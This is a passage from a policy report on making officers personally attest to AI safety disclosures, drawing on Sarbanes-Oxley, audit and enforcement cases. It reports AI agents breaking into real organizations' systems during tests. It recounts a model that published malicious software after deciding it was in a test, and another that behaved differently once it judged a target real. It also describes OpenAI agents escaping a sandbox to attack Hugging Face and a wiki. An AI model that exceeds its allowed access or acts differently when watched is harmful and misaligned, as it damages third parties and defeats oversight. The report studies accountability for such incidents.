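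The six reports of 16 September are a harder case. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI's reporting framework put incidents affecting third parties on a slower track, with an initial notice to follow as soon as possible, so omitting the portal was consistent with it. There can be good security reasons for this. An officer could still have attested that other incidents were under investigation without naming the agency or describing the weakness.

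### The missed test sessions at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments. The models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they did not.

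| Date | What happened | What an honest officer could have attested |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents took place | "We believe the test machines have no internet access, but we have not checked every route." |
| 24 July | Staff had found all three, a day after starting a review | "We have found three incidents and have stopped our cyber tests." |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account | "We searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The search may have missed others." |
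| August | Staff found a fourth incident, from January | "Our July count was too low." |
| 9 September | Anthropic disclosed the fourth | "We have now found four and are searching more widely." |

According to Anthropic, nobody at either company knew about the internet connection before the review, so the head of testing, if asked, would have sincerely given a wrong answer. Row 31 of the claims register is for this kind of problem, where the remedy is to try the connection. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every route to the internet would have helped reveal the fault sooner.

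Once it started looking, Anthropic acted faster than OpenAI did over the portal. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations within three days of finding the incidents, and published within a week of starting the review. But it began that review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and speed made the search less thorough. Anthropic later said it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents look through the transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR.

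The July account included a promise to update it if details changed. An officer could safely have signed "We found three incidents", but not "There were three incidents." Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported that, on a preliminary assessment, the company did not consider the January incident more severe than the others.

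### What a signatory cannot know

Even an expensive search can't prove that nothing remains to be found. Information Age reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organizations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the review went back as far as November 2025. An officer can attest to the dates and records such a search covers, but not to earlier activity or anything that wasn't logged.

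Test results have a similar limit. If the safeguards fail in one of twenty network tests, the observed failure rate is 5 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, assuming the tests are independent and resemble real attacks. Attackers can also try more than once, and at a true rate of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

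These figures still assume that the testers drew out the model's full capabilities. If they gave it one hour and poor tools, an attacker who gives it a week and better tools may succeed where they failed. How much anyone can infer from the model's failed attempt therefore depends partly on the testers' skill.

A model may also behave differently when it takes its surroundings for a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it was not, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It then published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Another model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns that these were not controlled comparisons, but they make it hard to assume that a model will behave the same way in a test as outside one. The difference could go either way,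 since a model that suspects a test might also behave better than it would with a real user.

Officers may also have to judge whether a safety threshold has been crossed. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If a company's safety threshold were a doubling of the rate, the interval would include values above and below it.

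Anthropic's threshold refers to "dramatic acceleration". thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he had to sign that report, he could attest to the data, the interval, his own judgment about the threshold and an informed outsider's disagreement.

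### Attesting to method and uncertainty

No officer can honestly guarantee that a model is safe. For the network tests, the officer could instead sign something like this:

> Our staff ran twenty tests of network intrusion on the version we are releasing. Each lasted up to eight hours. The safeguards held in nineteen and failed in one, under the conditions described in Annex A. We did not test longer attacks, and we do not know whether the model recognized these as tests. We judge the remaining risk low, but one of our four reviewers judged it moderate.

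Everything here except the last two sentences describes what staff did, found or didn't find out. An investigator can check it against the records, even if scientists later decide that eight hours was far too short. Readers can also challenge the judgment, because they can see the evidence for it and learn that a reviewer disagreed.

The signed disclosure should have to include the results and the company's judgment as well as the method. Otherwise, officers could sign "We followed our evaluation procedure" without disclosing what the procedure found. Chopra made much the same complaint about Facebook's privacy certifications. Officers should also have to state the limits of the testing specifically enough for an outside expert to know what to try next, as in "We did not test attacks longer than eight hours" rather than "All testing has limitations."

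### How the process fails

Sub-certifications can become a way to pass blame downward. The head of safety signs because the head of testing did, and the head of testing signs because a team leader did. Bad news can also get lost on the way up. If four people must each pass it on, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, it reaches the chief executive only about 41 per cent of the time. An investigator should compare when each person signed with the questions they asked and the documents they opened. If the head of safety received twelve statements at 4 p.m. and signed at 4.05 without asking anything, that signature added no information to the statements.

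Box-ticking is easier to spot over several releases. Suppose twelve owners each sign a statement for five releases, and none of the 60 statements reports an exception. If the test log for the same months contains lost results and failed safeguards, the owners were probably completing the form without checking. Identical answers copied from one release to the next also suggest box-ticking, as do committee minutes that record no changes to any claim.

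A release deadline can leave people with good questions but no time to answer them. To show whether this happened, the register should record when someone raised each question, when the owner answered it and when the chief executive approved the launch. If the approval came on Monday and the explanation for the twentieth test arrived on Wednesday, the chief executive signed without it. The company may have had ordinary reasons for fixing the launch date, but it could have moved the date or disclosed that the question was still open.

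Lawyers have legitimate reasons to edit a report, such as removing details that would help an attacker, but they can also cut a failed test because it would look bad in court. Comparing drafts will show that a result was removed, but may not show why. In the United States, attorney–client privilege can keep the lawyers' advice secret, although it doesn't protect the underlying test result. The company should therefore keep a separate log of every material deletion, with the business or security reason for it and the name of the person who approved it.

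Bad news can also go unreported because someone miscategorizes it. In September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. It reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, while the company dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had handled Hugging Face as a security incident but had seen the wiki incident as more like a research finding. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

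According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. Whether the wiki incident was such a breach is debatable. The most useful record would be the original triage entry, showing who classified the incident, when and why. If a company sends only "security incidents" to its disclosure committee, whoever makes that entry decides what the signatory will hear about.

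## Checking signed statements and pursuing false ones

Nobody can punish a false attestation until someone discovers it is false. The coordinator who keeps the claims register and the chief executive who signs both work for the developer. If they leave out the twentieth test, the omission will be discovered only if someone else looks for it or someone inside the company discloses it.

### Who discovers corporate fraud

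In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) identified who had exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The people whose job was to find fraud had exposed surprisingly few of the cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | How they might learn of the twentieth test |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | They ran it, or saw it in a draft |
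| Industry regulators | 16% | They demand the test log |
| Journalists | 14% | An employee leaks it, or an attack prompts questions |
| Auditors | 14% | They compare the log with the report |
| The SEC | 6% | It investigates what the company told investors |

The remaining 31 per cent surfaced in other ways. People and bodies with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35 per cent of the cases before Sarbanes-Oxley and slightly more than half afterwards.

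These shares cover only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds do so in normal times, and that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. It compares former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. The former clients came under unusual scrutiny, so frauds they had already begun were more likely to surface. Even that scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true share that comes to light is more likely to be below a third than above it.

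The 30 per cent chance of detection assumed earlier is therefore plausible for accounting fraud, but it may be too high for a safety report. False accounts tend to be exposed when a company runs out of cash, but outsiders may never discover that a safety test is missing, even if the model later causes harm.

Some invented figures show where an enforcer might gain most. Suppose an auditor has a 10 per cent chance of finding an omission from a signed statement, employees have a 15 per cent chance of reporting it, and a regulator and a journalist each have a 5 per cent chance of uncovering it. If these chances are independent, the omission comes to light 31 per cent of the time. Doubling the employees' chance raises the total to 43 per cent. If the auditor instead gets the full test log and its chance rises to 50 per cent, the total rises to 62 per cent.

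### What an auditor of an AI developer can see

Few outside assessors have that kind of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain that most assessments of AI developers use public information and products anyone can try, which rarely reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When developers do open their records, they negotiate the terms case by case and can heavily influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. A developer could therefore hire an evaluator to review only the nineteen successful network tests and truthfully announce that an outsider had confirmed them.

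Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach the first level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more private information and takes less on trust. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A current audit therefore can't show that a determined officer has hidden nothing, which is a good reason to make an officer personally vouch that the records are complete.

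The access they recommend includes governance records, interviews with staff and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records could be particularly useful because a large automated test leaves traces in the system that scheduled it, even if someone deletes its line from the test log, which is easy to do. If that system shows twenty jobs and the log shows nineteen tests, the auditor can ask about the job that wasn't logged.

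To keep auditors independent of the developers that pay them, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. They would also standardize contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and they want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited.

### The Gujarat experiment

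An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Polluting factories there had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories, and published the results in 2013.

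About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

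Because the trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, it can't cleanly show which change mattered most. The auditors also had an easier task than an AI evaluator would have, since they measured a physical quantity against a legal limit. To repeat a test of a model, a regulator would need the same version of the model, the same tools and enough computing power. With only a handful of capable AI evaluators, random assignment would also accomplish much less than it did in Gujarat, but a central fund and occasional repeat tests would still be possible with as few as three.

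### Scrushy, Sullivan and SolarWinds

Detecting a false statement does not guarantee a conviction, as the acquittal of HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy shows. He was the first chief executive charged with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. The fraud was not seriously in doubt. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy had directed it. But his lawyers attacked them as admitted liars hoping for lighter sentences, and prosecutors had few documents tying him to the false entries. The jury cleared him of all 36 remaining counts.

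Scrushy's signature proved that he had certified the reports, but not that he knew they were false. He fared worse in civil cases, which require less proof. In 2007 he settled with the SEC for $81 million and accepted a ban of at least five years on running public companies. In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion in a suit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf. HealthSouth itself paid the SEC $100 million.

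Prosecutors did better against Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, who had not signed a false certification. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the FTC about Uber's security, he learned that hackers had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid $100,000 to the hackers, who signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Sullivan did not tell the FTC. The breach became public a year later, after Uber had appointed a new chief executive and investigated the incident.

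In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Uber had paid $148 million to the states and avoided prosecution by cooperating. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the breach, although trial evidence indicated that Sullivan had told him about it.

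The false agreements and messages gave the jury evidence of what Sullivan knew and what he did about it. Prosecutors lacked such evidence against Scrushy. An attestation law can create similar evidence by requiring a dated record of the results the signatory saw. The separate ban on hiding results from a signatory should also cover hiding them from a regulator.

The SolarWinds case is closer to an AI developer's position. Russian hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including claims about the company's risk warnings, its announcement of the attack and its accounting controls.

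The judge allowed only the fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. The statement described the company's practices, such as requiring strong passwords and limiting staff access to sensitive systems, but internal messages suggested that those practices were often missing. SolarWinds had written it for customers, but the judge held that it could also mislead investors because anyone could read it. He let the claims against Brown proceed because the SEC alleged that Brown had largely written and approved the statement and knew about the problems. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so neither Brown nor the company paid it anything.

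A frontier AI framework resembles the Security Statement. The company publishes it outside its financial filings, either voluntarily or under a disclosure law, and customers and governments read it to decide whether to trust the company. It may also describe practices specifically enough for an investigator to compare them with internal records. "We test every model for network intrusion before release" is specific in this way, as is a claim about strong passwords, while a slogan about caring for safety is not.

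The comparison has limits, partly because frameworks contain more promises about the future than the Security Statement did. The SEC also had to show that investors were misled, which would be hard to show in a case against a privately owned developer. An attestation law could instead cover false statements to the public directly. And because the SEC's case ended before trial, no court decided whether the Security Statement was false.

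### Penalties for false cybersecurity certifications

Companies have paid penalties much more readily over cybersecurity certifications, but their officers rarely have. New York's financial regulator fined National Securities Corporation, a broker, $3 million in 2021. The company had certified that it complied with the cybersecurity rule in 2019, although it had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The cruise company Carnival, which held insurance licences in the state, paid $5 million in 2022 over several breaches and three years of improper certifications. In both cases, the regulator penalized the company but not the people who had signed the certifications.

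The US False Claims Act lets the federal government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for its money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues studied corporate fraud and found that such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits.

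In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne settled a suit by Brian Markus, its former head of cybersecurity, who claimed it had misrepresented its security to win government contracts. Aerojet paid $9 million without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million of that.

Another settlement involved a company that failed to correct a statement. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was minus 142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government had served a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025.

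The main exception to the pattern of companies paying alone was Jelly Bean Communications Design. In 2023 the company and its manager, Jeremy Spinks, agreed to pay $293,771 over poor security on a children's health insurance website. Spinks owned half of the company and was its only employee.

| Case | Did the individual pay? | Did the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| HealthSouth and Richard Scrushy | Acquitted of false certification, but an $81 million SEC settlement and a judgment of about $2.9 billion | $100 million to the SEC |
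| Uber and Joseph Sullivan | $50,000 and probation, for concealment | $148 million to the states |
| SolarWinds and Timothy Brown | Nothing to the SEC | Nothing to the SEC |
| National Securities | No | $3 million |
| Carnival | No | $5 million |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | No | $9 million |
| MORSECORP | No | $4.6 million |
| Jelly Bean and Jeremy Spinks | Yes, jointly with the company | $293,771 between them |

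These cases are prominent examples rather than a random sample, but the officers who signed false cybersecurity certifications at the larger companies seem to have faced very little personal risk. TSB's Carlos Abarca paid a fine because British law placed a duty on him as an individual that the regulator could enforce.

### Allegations against AI developers

In February 2026, the watchdog The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 after comparing the company's framework with the published account of GPT-5.3-Codex, which required no inside information. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording on extra safeguards was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous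 to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. It claimed that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No public penalty appears to have followed either allegation.

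Outsiders can find this kind of problem by comparing two public documents, or by noticing that a promised document is missing. The first dispute was easy to detect but would be hard to prove, because it depends on what the framework meant. The twentieth test would be hard for an outsider to notice, though the log makes it easy to prove. Even a watchdog that works from public documents may face pressure. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed the Midas Project for its communications with journalists and lawmakers. OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended a similar subpoena, sent to Encode, as part of preserving evidence in the company's dispute with Elon Musk.

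Incident reporting did not provide a check in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

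California then turned to older laws. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant monitoring, while breaking its own policies. Its title cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

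Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his inquiry. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but he claims it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

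California's suit names two OpenAI companies and no officers, though it leaves room to add up to 100 other defendants. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

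In a June 2026 suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" as OpenAI's founder and chief executive. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, and it must connect Altman to those assurances through his conduct and position. If he had signed them, the state would not have to prove that the statements were his, but it would still have to prove whatever state of mind the law required.

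Courts could also strike down disclosure laws before anyone enforces them. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding the company's claims about trade secrets too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling that the law unconstitutionally compels speech could also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A duty to sign an attestation also compels speech. It would probably be easier to defend if it covered facts, such as the number of tests, rather than opinions about risk.

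### What an enforcer needs

An investigator needs records that the company can't secretly change. A law could require developers to keep test logs, drafts, incident classifications and the tested version of each model for at least five years. Developers could also send the regulator a daily fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from the log's contents. The regulator couldn't learn anything about the tests from the code, but if somebody later deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the code. An investigator can't use fingerprints to find a test that nobody logged, so computing records and interviews with staff would still be necessary.

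Bonta's account of his subpoenas shows why the power to demand documents may not be enough. A developer's answer should include a separate attestation in which an officer lists where staff searched, everything the company withheld, and why. The regulator should also be able to interview the testers without their managers present. Courts would still have to protect legal advice and trade secrets, but neither justifies hiding the number of tests.

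The regulator needs staff who can understand the disclosures it receives. A lawyer can see that one list has nineteen entries and another has twenty, but may not notice that the developer combined ten failed trials into one "inconclusive" result. The Mondaq article points out that AB 2013 depends on the attorney general's capacity to enforce it, and that his office is building its own AI expertise. A small technical team could repeat a random sample of tests each year, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

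Employees are the most likely to know about the missing test, but SB 53 protects only some of them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The Act's own protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include the tester. A communications employee who saw the result disappear from a draft might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and a contractor might have even less protection. An attestation law should cover anyone who learns of a false statement through their work.

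Bonta has asked people with relevant information to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), but SB 53 offers them no reward. Dyck and colleagues found that money helped to explain why employees reported fraud, while reputation was generally a weak incentive. But a share of a small fine would be a weak incentive too. A tester who received 20 per cent of SB 53's $1 million maximum would get $200,000, which is little compared with $5 million of company shares that might fall in value. A legislature could set a minimum reward or raise the fine. It should pay only for information that proves accurate, and only to employees who didn't cause the omission.

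Finally, officers need protection for good-faith corrections, like that which Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for developers. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce damages from three times the government's loss to two if the wrongdoer reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and comes forward before any enforcement action begins. An attestation law could go further and waive the officer's whole penalty if the correction came within a fixed time. Under such a rule, when Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, whoever signed the July count could have corrected it without being penalized.

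The waiver shouldn't apply if the officer knew the statement was false when signing it, or if the correction came only after an investigator had asked for the log. A correction from MORSECORP might have qualified in July 2022, when the consultant reported the true score, but not by June 2023. A developer should also have to publish each correction next to the original report, so that readers can see repeated omissions. A developer that leaves out a failed test in four releases out of five probably needs an investigation, even if it says each omission was an honest mistake.

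## Measured effects in securities reporting and auditing

Executives of listed American companies have personally certified their companies' accounts since 2002, so researchers have had longer to study these certifications than most others. The accounts seem to have become more reliable afterwards, but Congress and regulators changed so many other rules at the same time that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the signatures. Some countries began requiring individual auditors to sign in their own names, which comes closer to testing the effect of a signature alone, but studies of those rules conflict.

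### Share prices after the SEC's 2002 order

On 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom disclosed its accounting fraud, the SEC issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* to 947 companies, all with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. Their chief executives and finance chiefs had to either swear that their recent reports were accurate or explain under oath why they couldn't. The deadline for most of the companies was 14 August.

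Researchers mostly studied the order through share prices. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured the "abnormal return", the part of a day's movement that the market didn't explain.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem examined 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no unusual price movement when executives certified, or just after the deadline at companies whose executives had not certified. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*. That is plausible, because the companies that failed to certify were already bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble.

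A signature can also be informative and still hardly move the share price, if investors already expect it. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the executives sign and $80 if they refuse. If investors think there is a 95 per cent chance of a signature, the share trades at $99 beforehand and gains $1 when the executives sign. If investors are 99.5 per cent sure, it gains only 10 cents, which a researcher couldn't distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

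Investors may have been less sure about banks, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied 40 banking groups covered by the order. On the day a bank certified, its shares rose by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent more than expected, which was not statistically significant. When the first two banks certified on 31 July, shares in those that had not yet certified also rose, possibly because investors expected them to follow. The rises on that day and on each bank's own certification day totalled 0.85 to 1 per cent, which was statistically significant.

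Hirtle found no such rise at the 25 next-largest banks, which the order didn't cover, so general banking news is less likely to explain her result. Still, the sample is small, and the total depends heavily on one day, the day after President Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley. The larger banks might have reacted to the Act differently from the smaller ones. Many of the banks also filed their quarterly reports on the day they certified, although Hirtle got similar results from the 15 that didn't.

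Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, looked beyond banks and found positive average returns at companies whose executives had certified by 14 August. The gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold the shares also narrowed, which suggests dealers were less worried about trading with someone better informed. As one would expect if signatures reassure investors, the gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, had used Arthur Andersen as their auditor or had recorded revenue aggressively.

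Chang and colleagues studied the same order and deadline as Bhattacharya and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. The average effect was probably so small that whether researchers found one depended on their choice of methods. Griffin (2003) described some of those choices in a letter to the SEC that enclosed a draft study written with David Lont. He criticized Bhattacharya and colleagues for including the days around certification when they calculated normal volatility, which would make unusual movement on those days harder to see. They also had not separated certifications from earnings announcements.

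In their own study, Griffin and Lont measured the size of price movements, regardless of direction, and compared it with the same companies' movements in earlier years. They found unusually large movements around the order, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley and the first certifications. Investors evidently noticed the new duty, but Griffin thought they were reacting partly to uncertainty about its cost, so the larger movements don't show that the signatures reassured anyone.

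Who signs may also matter. According to *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification*, returns were higher when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares or sat on other companies' boards. Investors may have trusted executives with more to lose, but the higher returns may also reflect differences in the kinds of companies those executives run.

None of these studies measured whether the accounts were true. If every company had already been honest, a signature that removed investors' doubts would still raise the share price. A dishonest executive's signature would also raise it if investors believed it. And if an executive found and corrected an error while preparing to sign, the accounts would become more accurate but the price might fall.

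### Accruals, restatements and control weaknesses

Other researchers have looked for signs of manipulation in the accounts themselves. Accountants record many items before cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't yet paid for. These items, called accruals, depend partly on estimates, so managers can use them to improve a disappointing result. If a company reports a $14 million profit but took in only a net $10 million in cash, it has $4 million of accruals. If a statistical model based on its sales and assets predicts $3 million, researchers call the remaining $1 million "abnormal". That might be manipulation, or customers might just have paid late that quarter.

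Mastrolia (2009) used this method in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?* to examine the two certification requirements, sections 302 and 906. Abnormal accruals fell at companies that had manipulated their profits aggressively before the Act, but reporting got worse at those that had manipulated them least. The first result is consistent with deterrence, but both could be partly due to chance, because companies picked for an unusually high or low figure tend to be closer to the average when measured again.

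A University of Hawaii thesis, *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, separated the effect of the SEC's order from that of the Act. It found that the order reduced upward manipulation of profits, but this result held under only some of the models used to estimate accruals. It also found no consistent evidence that companies that certified late had inflated their profits more than others, so a late signature seems to be a poor warning sign of inflated profits.

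Some companies had their executives certify the accounts before any law required it. According to *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), these companies were less likely to inflate their profits. However, executives with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so the honesty may have led to the signature. A voluntary signature is therefore a useful signal to readers, but this finding doesn't show that requiring other executives to sign would make them more honest.

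Lower abnormal accruals don't prove that manipulation stopped. Managers can also reach a profit target by cutting research or postponing maintenance. Crews and Wilson's *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality* treats this "real" earnings management separately from the accounting kind. A company that does this can still have accurate accounts. An AI developer could similarly cancel a test that it expected its safeguards to fail.

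A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is more direct evidence of an error, but restatements can increase even as reporting improves. Suppose 100 companies publish false accounts before a law and 30 have to correct them, while afterwards only 80 publish false accounts but 50 have to correct them. American restatements rose for several years after Sarbanes-Oxley and then fell, which could mean that companies first caught old errors and then made fewer new ones, though the figures alone can't confirm this.

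The number of control weaknesses that companies disclose is just as hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder will find more. Disclosing a weakness also doesn't mean fixing it. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, explain that the Act required companies to disclose weaknesses but not to change their control systems, and relied on investors and the risk of lawsuits to make them act.

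### Why the signature is hard to isolate

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of Sarbanes-Oxley. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that research on whether the Act had caused this was weak.

Certification was a small part of the Act. Congress also created a new regulator for auditors, required audit firms to rotate the partner in charge every five years, and banned them from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. It gave control over hiring auditors to committees of independent directors instead of management. Under the new rules, consulting and other non-audit work fell from almost 51 per cent of the fees that audit clients paid in 2002 to about 21 per cent in 2005. Regardless of who signs a client's figures, an auditor may be quicker to challenge them if it no longer hopes to win the client's consulting work.

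Section 404 of the Act also required auditors to test larger companies' internal controls from late 2004. Researchers who compare accounts from before 2002 with accounts from after 2004 therefore can't separate the effect of the officers' signatures from that of the auditors' tests. The two years in between are better for studying certification, but they came just after the collapse of Enron, WorldCom and Arthur Andersen. Finance chiefs who had watched other executives face prosecution had good reason to correct their accounts even without a new signature requirement.

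Even the August 2002 deadline was not a clean test, because a price movement that day could be a response to either of two sets of certifications. A former SEC lawyer explained in PBS's *Vouching for Veracity* that both arrived that day, one covering old reports under the SEC's order and the other required by the new Act.

The best remedy would be a comparison group of similar companies whose officers didn't sign. The SEC's order briefly provided one because it covered only companies above a revenue threshold, and Hirtle used the banks below that threshold. But the SEC extended certification to all listed companies on 29 August 2002, two weeks after the main deadline, which left almost no time to see how accounts changed at companies whose officers hadn't signed.

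### The audit partner's signature

Accounting firms traditionally sign audit reports in the firm's name. Several governments have also required the partner in charge of the audit to sign or be named. The firm's duties to the client stay much the same, so these rules come closer to isolating the effect of adding a person's name.

Britain's signature requirement applies to financial years beginning in April 2008 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts before and after the change, and also matched the companies with others in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies narrowly met a profit target, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts.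 The comparison with other countries generally supported the conclusion that British audits had improved. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (Liu, 2017) found that the information available to analysts of British companies also improved, partly because of better audits.

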